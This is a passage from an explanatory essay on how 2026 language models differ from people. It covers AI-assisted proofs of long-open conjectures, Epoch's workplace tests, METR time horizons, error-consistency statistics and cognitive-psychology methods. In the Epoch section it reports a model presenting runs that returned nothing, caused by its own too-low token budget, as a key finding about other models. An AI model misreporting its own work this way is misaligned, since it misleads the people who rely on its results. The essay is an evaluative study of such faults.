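Different errors are stronger evidence of different mechanisms here than usual, because the researchers could name a part that people have and LLaVA apparently lacks, and predict which errors its absence should affect. The scarcity of formal errors and the lack of a word-length effect both fit that explanation, even if the full pattern of matches doesn't hold when the software changes.

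The conclusion applies to how LLaVA produces words. A damaged LLaVA is not a reliable guide to choosing a treatment for a patient who says "mat" for "cat". But adding two numbers or working out who chased whom in a written sentence doesn't require assembling speech sounds, so the missing stage is no reason to expect a model to fail at either. The matching semantic errors also don't show that LLaVA and the brain handle meaning in the same way, since two different systems can both confuse a moth with a butterfly.

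## Research mathematics and ordinary work: the uneven abilities of 2026 models

In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But when a research group gave the best models tasks from its own staff's work, they completed none to the standard it expects of employees. Any account of how models differ from people has to explain both results.

### Four problems solved

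In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

The Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point. In the example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 at every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can always undo the first.

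A counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. Checking a counterexample only requires multiplying out the determinant, confirming that all the variables cancel, and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three polynomials of degree 5 in three variables have up to 168 coefficients between them, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ candidates to try.

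In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Under the hypothesis, the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*, but the new algorithm's time grows more slowly. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that a Claude model found without human input.

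The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, at 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this error can't exceed about 550, and that the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the given number.

According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, having worked with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, the organisations behind Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it.

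### Would a mathematician have tried it?

In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, describes starting from a simpler setting and steering the work towards one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. By Alpöge's account, Claude then made a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge therefore chose the overall strategy, and it was one that other mathematicians would have tried, since starting with an easier version of a problem is one of the oldest tactics in mathematics.

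The finished proof is much less human. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until someone extracts the main ideas, nobody can say whether they are strange or just buried in detail. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was easier for people to work with. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Its ideas therefore can't have been very alien, even though a model found the core algorithm by itself.

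An unfamiliar method doesn't make a proof less valid, just as 36 + 59 is still 95 when a model adds with circles. The four results come from geometry, algebra, computer science and number theory, so a narrow trick is unlikely to explain them. But only successes make the news, so we can't use these four results to estimate how often models fail at problems of this kind.

### A day's work at Epoch

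The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results as it would a person's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

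A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that the work is two thirds done. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. (Lawsen accused the Apple researchers of a similar mistake with the Tower of Hanoi, so people are not above suspicion here.)

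In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, and again no model reached the staff standard on any task. The same faults kept coming back:

- The models reused existing ideas when the task called for new ones.
- They settled for their first attempt.
- They had trouble picking out the most important findings.
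- They preferred their own output to better work by people.

No model passed any task partly because Epoch drops the tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with the ARC puzzles, a test that keeps only the tasks models fail will always show a gap. The faults are still real, and surprising in systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

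### Difficulty measured in working hours

The evaluator METR compares very different tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The time the model takes isn't counted.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how this worked for METR's earlier set of 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. If *p* is a model's chance of completing a task that takes people a time *t*, METR's formula is

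log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The horizon is the time at which *p* is one half. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, the formula gives it a 77 percent chance on a one-hour task and 23 percent on a sixteen-hour task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

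The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

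### Are the same things hard for both?

METR's formula assumes that tasks are harder for models when they take people longer, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared those estimates with the human times.

The time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for AI well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task was barely harder for the models than a typical two-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a March note, METR (2026) had thought it fairly unlikely that letting difficulty for models differ from human time would move the results beyond its margins of error.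 Nguyen and Fithian's corrections moved them beyond those margins for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They also found that when a model tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. If success depended only on how long a task takes a human, the figure would have been about 60 percent. So a model with a 27-hour horizon reliably does some 27-hour tasks and reliably fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each, and we can't tell which from their length.

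Outside software, human difficulty often predicts model success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time a task takes people hardly predicted models' success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the answers of thousands of models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, then compared this ranking with measures such as school grade and answer length. Most correlations were close to zero, and the highest was 0.56. These measures are only stand-ins for human difficulty, though, since the grade in which a topic is taught doesn't show how many pupils get a question wrong. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between the difficulty ratings of 2,000 competition problems and the accuracy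 of 35 models, so problems that were harder for people did tend to be harder for models.

Direct comparisons with people are better evidence. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models the same six cognitive tasks as children. Broadly, the same tasks were hard for both, but within a task, how hard each question was for models mostly correlated only weakly with how hard it was for children. Children were relatively better at addition and at mentally rotating flat shapes, and models at fractions and at rotating solid shapes. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with three human judgements per item on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on items that more people got right, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers inspected those items and found no single cause.

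Long software tasks may be a special case because they have many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, observed that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. More steps take a person longer and give a model more chances to make a mistake. The time a task takes people could therefore predict a model's failures quite well even if people and models found completely different steps hard. That would also explain why the match is weaker for single questions, where length matters little.

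### Four explanations

People explain the unevenness in at least four ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Where models should do worst | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of mind | In places human experience doesn't suggest, shared by models of the same design | A different design |
| Training concentrated where answers can be checked | Where no program can score the result | More training on the neglected tasks, or new ways to score them |
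| No continual learning | In jobs that people learn over months | Lasting memory, or weights that keep changing |
| Unstated context | On instructions that omit what insiders know | Fuller instructions |

The children's results fit the idea of a different kind of mind, since few people would have guessed that solid shapes are easier to rotate. But the idea only vaguely predicts where failures should occur, and models of similar design don't all share the same ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gap is small, but a general difference between transformers and people can't explain why one transformer leads in mathematics and another in software.

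The training explanation is more specific. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, so there are plenty of correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but prioritises automating AI research and alignment. If he is right, a model's mathematical ability depends partly on what its developer chooses to work on, which favours the training explanation over any fixed limit. But this is a developer's opinion about a subject where answers are unusually easy to check, and it doesn't show that more focus would improve a model's ability to choose research questions as much.

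METR's results are similar. The models did worst on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adds that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The older software tasks may also have made the models look more capable than they are. *How to game the METR plot* argues that many of the longer ones were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so progress continues, though more slowly, on tasks without a checkable answer.

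Unstated context could explain much of the same evidence, because a conjecture comes with everything one needs to know, while an office task rarely does. Tasks for which the two explanations predict different results can separate them. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, where nearly everything relevant is on the page but no program can check the answer. The models did worse than people, as the training explanation predicts. However, people have an advantage on that task because human judgement partly defines success.

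*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models on questions that have a clear answer but depend on an unstated requirement. The title is an example, because the car has to be at the car wash and walking would leave it at home. Several of the weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like the others'.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that context matters in longer work. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. The horizons come from different tasks and methods, so the exact ratio means little,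 but such a large gap is hard to dismiss. It is unclear from either figure whether people stepped in to supply missing information or to correct bad judgement.

The case for continual learning is plausible but has the least direct evidence. An employee who gets a chart back with corrections does better next time, whereas a model with fixed weights has to rely on whatever notes it receives. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre but not an employee's, which fits this explanation because a contractor also lacks experience of the organisation. Other faults fit less well. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered graph. Another fault was failing to notice that a fifth of an experiment's runs returned nothing, and noticing that doesn't require months in the job or inside knowledge.

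Training seems to explain the broad pattern best, and missing context seems to make real work harder still. Giving the same models Epoch's tasks with much fuller instructions would be a good test of how much context matters. Missing context would be the main obstacle if their scores rose to the staff standard, but not if the models still stopped at their first attempt.

### Uneven and still dangerous

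Pachocki argues that AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, and his argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right. His main example is cybersecurity, where he says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Mitchell is right that models lack bodies, but this doesn't reduce the danger, because an agent that could reach all but the most secure infrastructure would affect much of the world without one.

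The argument is stronger for danger than for usefulness. One weak ability can spoil a whole job, as it did at Epoch, because a report with good data and a wrong conclusion is a bad report. An attacker needs only one way in and can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, which makes hacking the kind of checkable task that models learn best. A long campaign also takes judgement, and a model that misreads its own experiment may also misread its own attack. This may limit models acting alone, but a person using a model to carry out an attack can supply the judgement.

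### Forecasts of what models could never do

LeCun and Browning claimed that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Today's leading models are not quite a counterexample, because they also learn from images and from the results of their own attempts, and because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence of a humanlike mind. But the claim was a poor reason to rule out research mathematics, which people can write down more completely than almost anything else they do.

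LeCun made a more precise argument in talks in 2023. Small errors add up over a long answer, as they do in long sums and the Tower of Hanoi, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. The arithmetic is sound. If each line has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance that 17 million lines are all right is about four in 100 million. But the argument leaves out correction. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can then try again, so mistakes don't have to build up. ARC-AGI-3's designers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and they also turned out to be wrong within about six months.

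Extrapolation did better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from early 2026 that extended METR's trend and put the best horizon at the end of the year at 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The author soon considered this too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. But the trend covers only the kind of task that METR measures, so nobody could have used it to predict that a model with a horizon of a day would misread its own failed runs.

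## How to compare people and models fairly

A test score reveals little about how a system arrived at its answers. Psychologists have long had this problem with animals and babies, who can't explain what they did. In a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, Mitchell argued that AI researchers should borrow the methods psychologists developed for such cases. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles, which Mitchell also discusses in a 2026 *AI Magazine* article.

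1. *Watch for your own anthropomorphic bias.* People automatically read human traits into faces and fluent speech. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is in fact terrified.
2. *Doubt every hypothesis, including your own.* Think of other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, and design control experiments to test for them.
3. *Vary the test.* Change the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to a system with the ability, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they shuffled the alphabet.
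4. *Be curious about mechanisms.* Find out how the system reached its answers. Asking for its rule, as in the ConceptARC study, gives a first approximation.
5. *Separate performance from competence.* Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists, but they may forget about it or be unable to coordinate the movements.
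6. *Study the failures.* Look at what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and take results seriously when they contradict the hypothesis.

The list protects better against overrating a model than against underrating it. Separating performance from competence helps when a system fails for irrelevant reasons. But nothing on the list stops a researcher from dismissing an ability because the mechanism behind it is unfamiliar, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend methods from animal research to guard against both overrating and underrating.

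### A clever horse and a climbing puppet

In 1904 admirers hailed a German horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. Hans answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, and could apparently also read a clock and identify composers. Sceptics suspected a trick by the trainer, but Hans did just as well when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that the abilities were genuine.

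By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that the horse, Hans, was reading tiny changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst could not fully suppress these changes in his own expression even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away was a sensible control, but it tested only for fraud by the trainer. Every other questioner who knew the answer still gave it away. Pfungst's controls worked because the two explanations predicted different results. A horse that was reading faces, unlike one that could add, would fail when the questioner didn't know the sum.

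Rival explanations can take much longer to sort out. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. One shape tried to climb a hill and failed. In one scene a second shape, the helper, pushed it to the top, and in another a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both, nearly all the babies reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others, and they ran controls for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement.

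In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the hinderer's scene, the babies preferred the hinderer. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies' choices split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have made it harder to see that the climber was trying to reach the top. In 2024, a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The original hypothesis now looks doubtful, and the bounce explanation may be unnecessary too, since there may be no preference to explain.

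Mitchell regrets that such exchanges are rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss follow-up work as "incremental". The field's pace also makes them harder. Babies changed little between 2007 and 2024, but the dispute over GPT-3 and shuffled alphabets had hardly begun when newer models replaced the ones in question. Researchers can still rerun the same questions and controls on each new model, which takes far less time than recruiting babies.

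### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may have failed on the same 20 questions or on 40 different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, to tell such cases apart:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right on 80% of the questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. With these accuracies, κ depends on how many questions they both get wrong.

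| Questions both get wrong, out of 100 | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive interpretation of κ for two systems with equal accuracy. A κ of 0.69 would result if the second system copied its result, right or wrong, from the first on 69 percent of the questions and was independent of it on the rest.

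*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and AI agents on questions about collections of documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro were both about 82 percent accurate, but κ, which measures how far they agreed beyond chance in which questions they got right, was only 0.24. When only the people failed, they had mostly misunderstood something, whereas when only Gemini failed, it was as likely to have missed the right document as to have misunderstood it. The paper concludes that people and agents solve "fundamentally different subsets" of the questions. That is too strong, because these figures imply that both were right on about 71 percent of the questions and differed in their mistakes on the rest.

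A high κ doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, since different procedures can give identical results, as Anna's and Ben's did with the dictionary. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy, but this holds only if the errors are systematic. Two people who both add in columns and sometimes slip at random will get different sums wrong, and their κ will be near zero. Testing each system twice and calculating κ between the two runs would show how much of its error is random.

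People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared ten people on a test of how they group shapes by eye. Agreement between pairs of people (κ) averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. So a modest κ between a model and one person isn't evidence that the model thinks in a nonhuman way, unless people agree with each other much more than that.

Unequal accuracy is the biggest problem for κ. If a model gets 95 percent right and people get 75 percent, κ can't exceed 0.27, even if the model fails only on questions that people also fail. A perfect model has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes, and the formula divides by zero for two perfect systems. Klein and colleagues add that even with 400 questions, κ's margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, and that many published differences between image-recognition models were too small to trust.

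Sorting mistakes by type is difficult because someone has to judge what type each mistake is. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used the same statistic, κ, and found that raters agreed far better on whether a model's answer was correct than on how it had gone wrong. For how the answer had gone wrong, κ was 0.09 overall and 0.18 without a batch that included faulty translations. A claim that people and models make different kinds of mistakes therefore needs judgments from more than one rater.

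### The same effect with different errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 classic psychological experiments and compared the results with published human data. In one experiment, the 2-back task, letters appear one after another and the subject says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. Both people and models gave more false alarms to lures than to other non-matching letters. But models also gave false alarms to 33 percent of the non-matching letters that weren't lures, compared with 7 percent for people, and they hardly distinguished lures from true matches.

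In the Stroop task, the subject names the colour of a word. When the word named a different colour, such as "red" shown in blue, people's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent and the models' from 93 to 56 percent. For the nine largest models that answered without reasoning first, the difference from people on this task was small and uncertain, but in the 2-back task they gave even more excess false alarms than the group as a whole. Larger models were therefore not consistently closer to people.

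Hou and colleagues also compared how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in people and models. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 71 percent of the time for people and 57 percent for models, where guessing would give 50. The researchers then replaced the models' stated confidence with the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible answers. In the 41 models where this worked well enough, the figure was 76 percent. Those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that their stated confidence mostly left out.

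No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the changes in format. The models had all the earlier letters in their context, which should have made the 2-back task easier, but they may not have understood the instructions. All 54 were open models, and 51 answered without reasoning first. The three that did reason first were the only ones to beat people at telling matches from lures, so the false alarms may not be a good guide to the leading models of 2026.

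Memory for digits is a cleaner comparison, because *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models on the same tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Instructing the models to behave like human participants made no difference, but reminding them that people have limited memory brought a few models' scores closer to people's. The researchers also built a version in which a model had to answer from four short notes it had written, and this brought many models' scores much closer.

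People and models still made different mistakes. When people got a sequence wrong, 55 percent of their answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87 percent for models that had been reminded of human limits. Those models typically changed a digit or two in the middle. For example, one turned 67260827499 into 67268827499. Models with four notes tended to stop early, giving 31034 for 31034131. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71 percent of the time for people, 56 percent for the reminded models and 94 percent for those with notes. Someone who compared only the length of the longest correct sequence could easily have concluded that the notes reproduced human memory.

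### Whose categories?

All these comparisons start from abilities that psychologists defined for people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do the same on a larger scale in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would test a system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on each faculty, using the same tasks, instructions and tools for both. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

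The framework measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues think that some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI, and that AI systems probably have processes that people lack. A profile with ten headings taken from human cognition can't show those processes, which matters for a general account of what a system can do but not for the question of whether it can do everything people can. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Position* that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

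We can partly test whether human categories suit models. If "working memory" is a real unit in models, a model's score on one memory task should help predict its scores on others. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five traditional groups and tried to predict the scores of model families they had left out. Adding the group scores to a general measure of ability reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent, which could be chance. About one in seven random groupings did at least as well. This is a reason not to take the categories for granted, but 13 tasks are too few to show that the categories are wrong.

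Millière and Rathkopf propose a revisable template as a middle course. A researcher tests the model's behaviour, then looks at the mechanism and revises the description of the ability accordingly. The researcher then uses the revised description to come up with new behavioural tests.

Addition shows how categories based on human thinking could be revised. The usual human method includes carrying, but Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate of the sum with the exact last digit, so "estimating the size" describes its method better than "carrying". The new category also predicts that when the estimate is off by more than five, the answer will be wrong by exactly ten, whether or not the problem involves a carry. A researcher who could revise categories freely might explain away any failure, so a revision should be accepted only if it predicts results that the old category didn't.

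### Distinctions without a human name

Revision might eventually lead to categories that people can't understand at all. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may use "xeno-representations", distinctions that no human concept adequately captures.

Their formal argument treats a model's internal state as a point in a space and a property as any set of such points. One property might be the set of all states in which the model is about to refuse a request. Every description that people can write is a finite string of symbols, so one could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can then assign a different state to each number and build a new property that includes state 1 exactly when the property with description 1 leaves it out, and likewise for every later state. The new property differs from each described property in at least one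 state, so it has no description. This is Georg Cantor's proof that an infinite set has more subsets than any numbered list can contain.

Real networks have a finite number of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, so every property can in principle be described. But *N* states give 2ᴺ properties, and most of these can't be described much more briefly than by listing every state they include.

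The counting argument proves that indescribable properties are possible, but not that any model uses one. It applies equally to any other system with enough states, including the weather. It also has little bearing on the properties that a trained network does use, because the network's connection strengths and the program that runs them are already a finite description of everything it computes. The argument can't settle the remaining question of whether people could grasp some of those properties in a form simpler than the network itself.

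Pierucci and colleagues call the existence of xeno-representations an empirical question. For evidence, they say, researchers would have to find the same internal pattern repeatedly, show that altering it has specific effects, and find that every attempt to say what it means is poor or unstable. Their examples, such as a meaningful point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, are hypothetical. They make a good case that the familiar concepts interpretability research keeps finding are weak evidence against xeno-representations. Most of the field's methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "sentiment", and search for a match, so they would tend to miss anything else.

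Even a pattern that met all three conditions might be one that people could understand but haven't yet. One network learned to add by turning numbers into angles, although nobody had given it the concept of an angle. It looked opaque until researchers recognised the trigonometry.

### A protocol for one ability

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can make transitive inferences, such as concluding from "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" that Ana is taller than Carl. The right answers follow from the meaning of "taller", so the researcher doesn't need human data to define success.

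Next, the researcher should think of shortcuts the model could use. Suppose five people, from tallest to shortest, are Ana, Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed, and the model gets the four comparisons between neighbours in random order. A question about Ana and Ed would be a poor test, because Ana appears only as the taller person and Ed only as the shorter one, so the model could answer without connecting the comparisons. A question about Ben and Dora rules out that shortcut, because each appears once as the taller person and once as the shorter. The model might still guess that Ben is taller because he is a man, so the researcher should repeat the problem with the two names swapped.

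A control like Pfungst's removes the information that a real inference would need. Without the comparison between Carl and Dora, one can't tell whether Ben is taller than Dora, and a model that still picks Ben is relying on something else. The researcher can also replace "is taller than" with "is a friend of", which doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. None of these controls needs human data either.

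If the model fails, the researcher should look for obstacles. They can ask about neighbours such as Ben and Carl to check that the model has taken in the comparisons, and let it reason in writing so that it has enough steps to connect them. If the model succeeds, the researcher can use longer lists to find where it starts to make mistakes.

Those mistakes can help identify the mechanism. If the model places all the names along an internal line, it should mostly confuse people of similar height. If it follows the comparisons link by link, it should make more errors on people far apart in the order, because there are more links to get wrong. The researcher can then test the likelier explanation inside the network, for example by swapping the internal positions of Ben and Dora and checking whether the answer reverses.

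A researcher needs human data once the claim is about people. To say that the model is better or worse than people, the researcher has to give both the same problems with matched instructions and practice, as Lampinen's reply on nested sentences showed, and decide whether the comparisons stay visible. To say that the model makes human-like mistakes, the researcher needs several hundred problems on which people and the model are about equally accurate, and has to test some people twice to measure how consistent each person is and how well people agree with each other. Such problems may not exist. If the model is perfect on every list short enough for people to manage, it makes no mistakes for κ to compare with theirs, and the researcher would have to compare something else, such as the time people take and the number of tokens the model writes.

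When success depends on how people react, the comparison has to start with human data. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model can explain transitive inference to ten-year-olds first has to see how ten-year-olds respond to its explanations.
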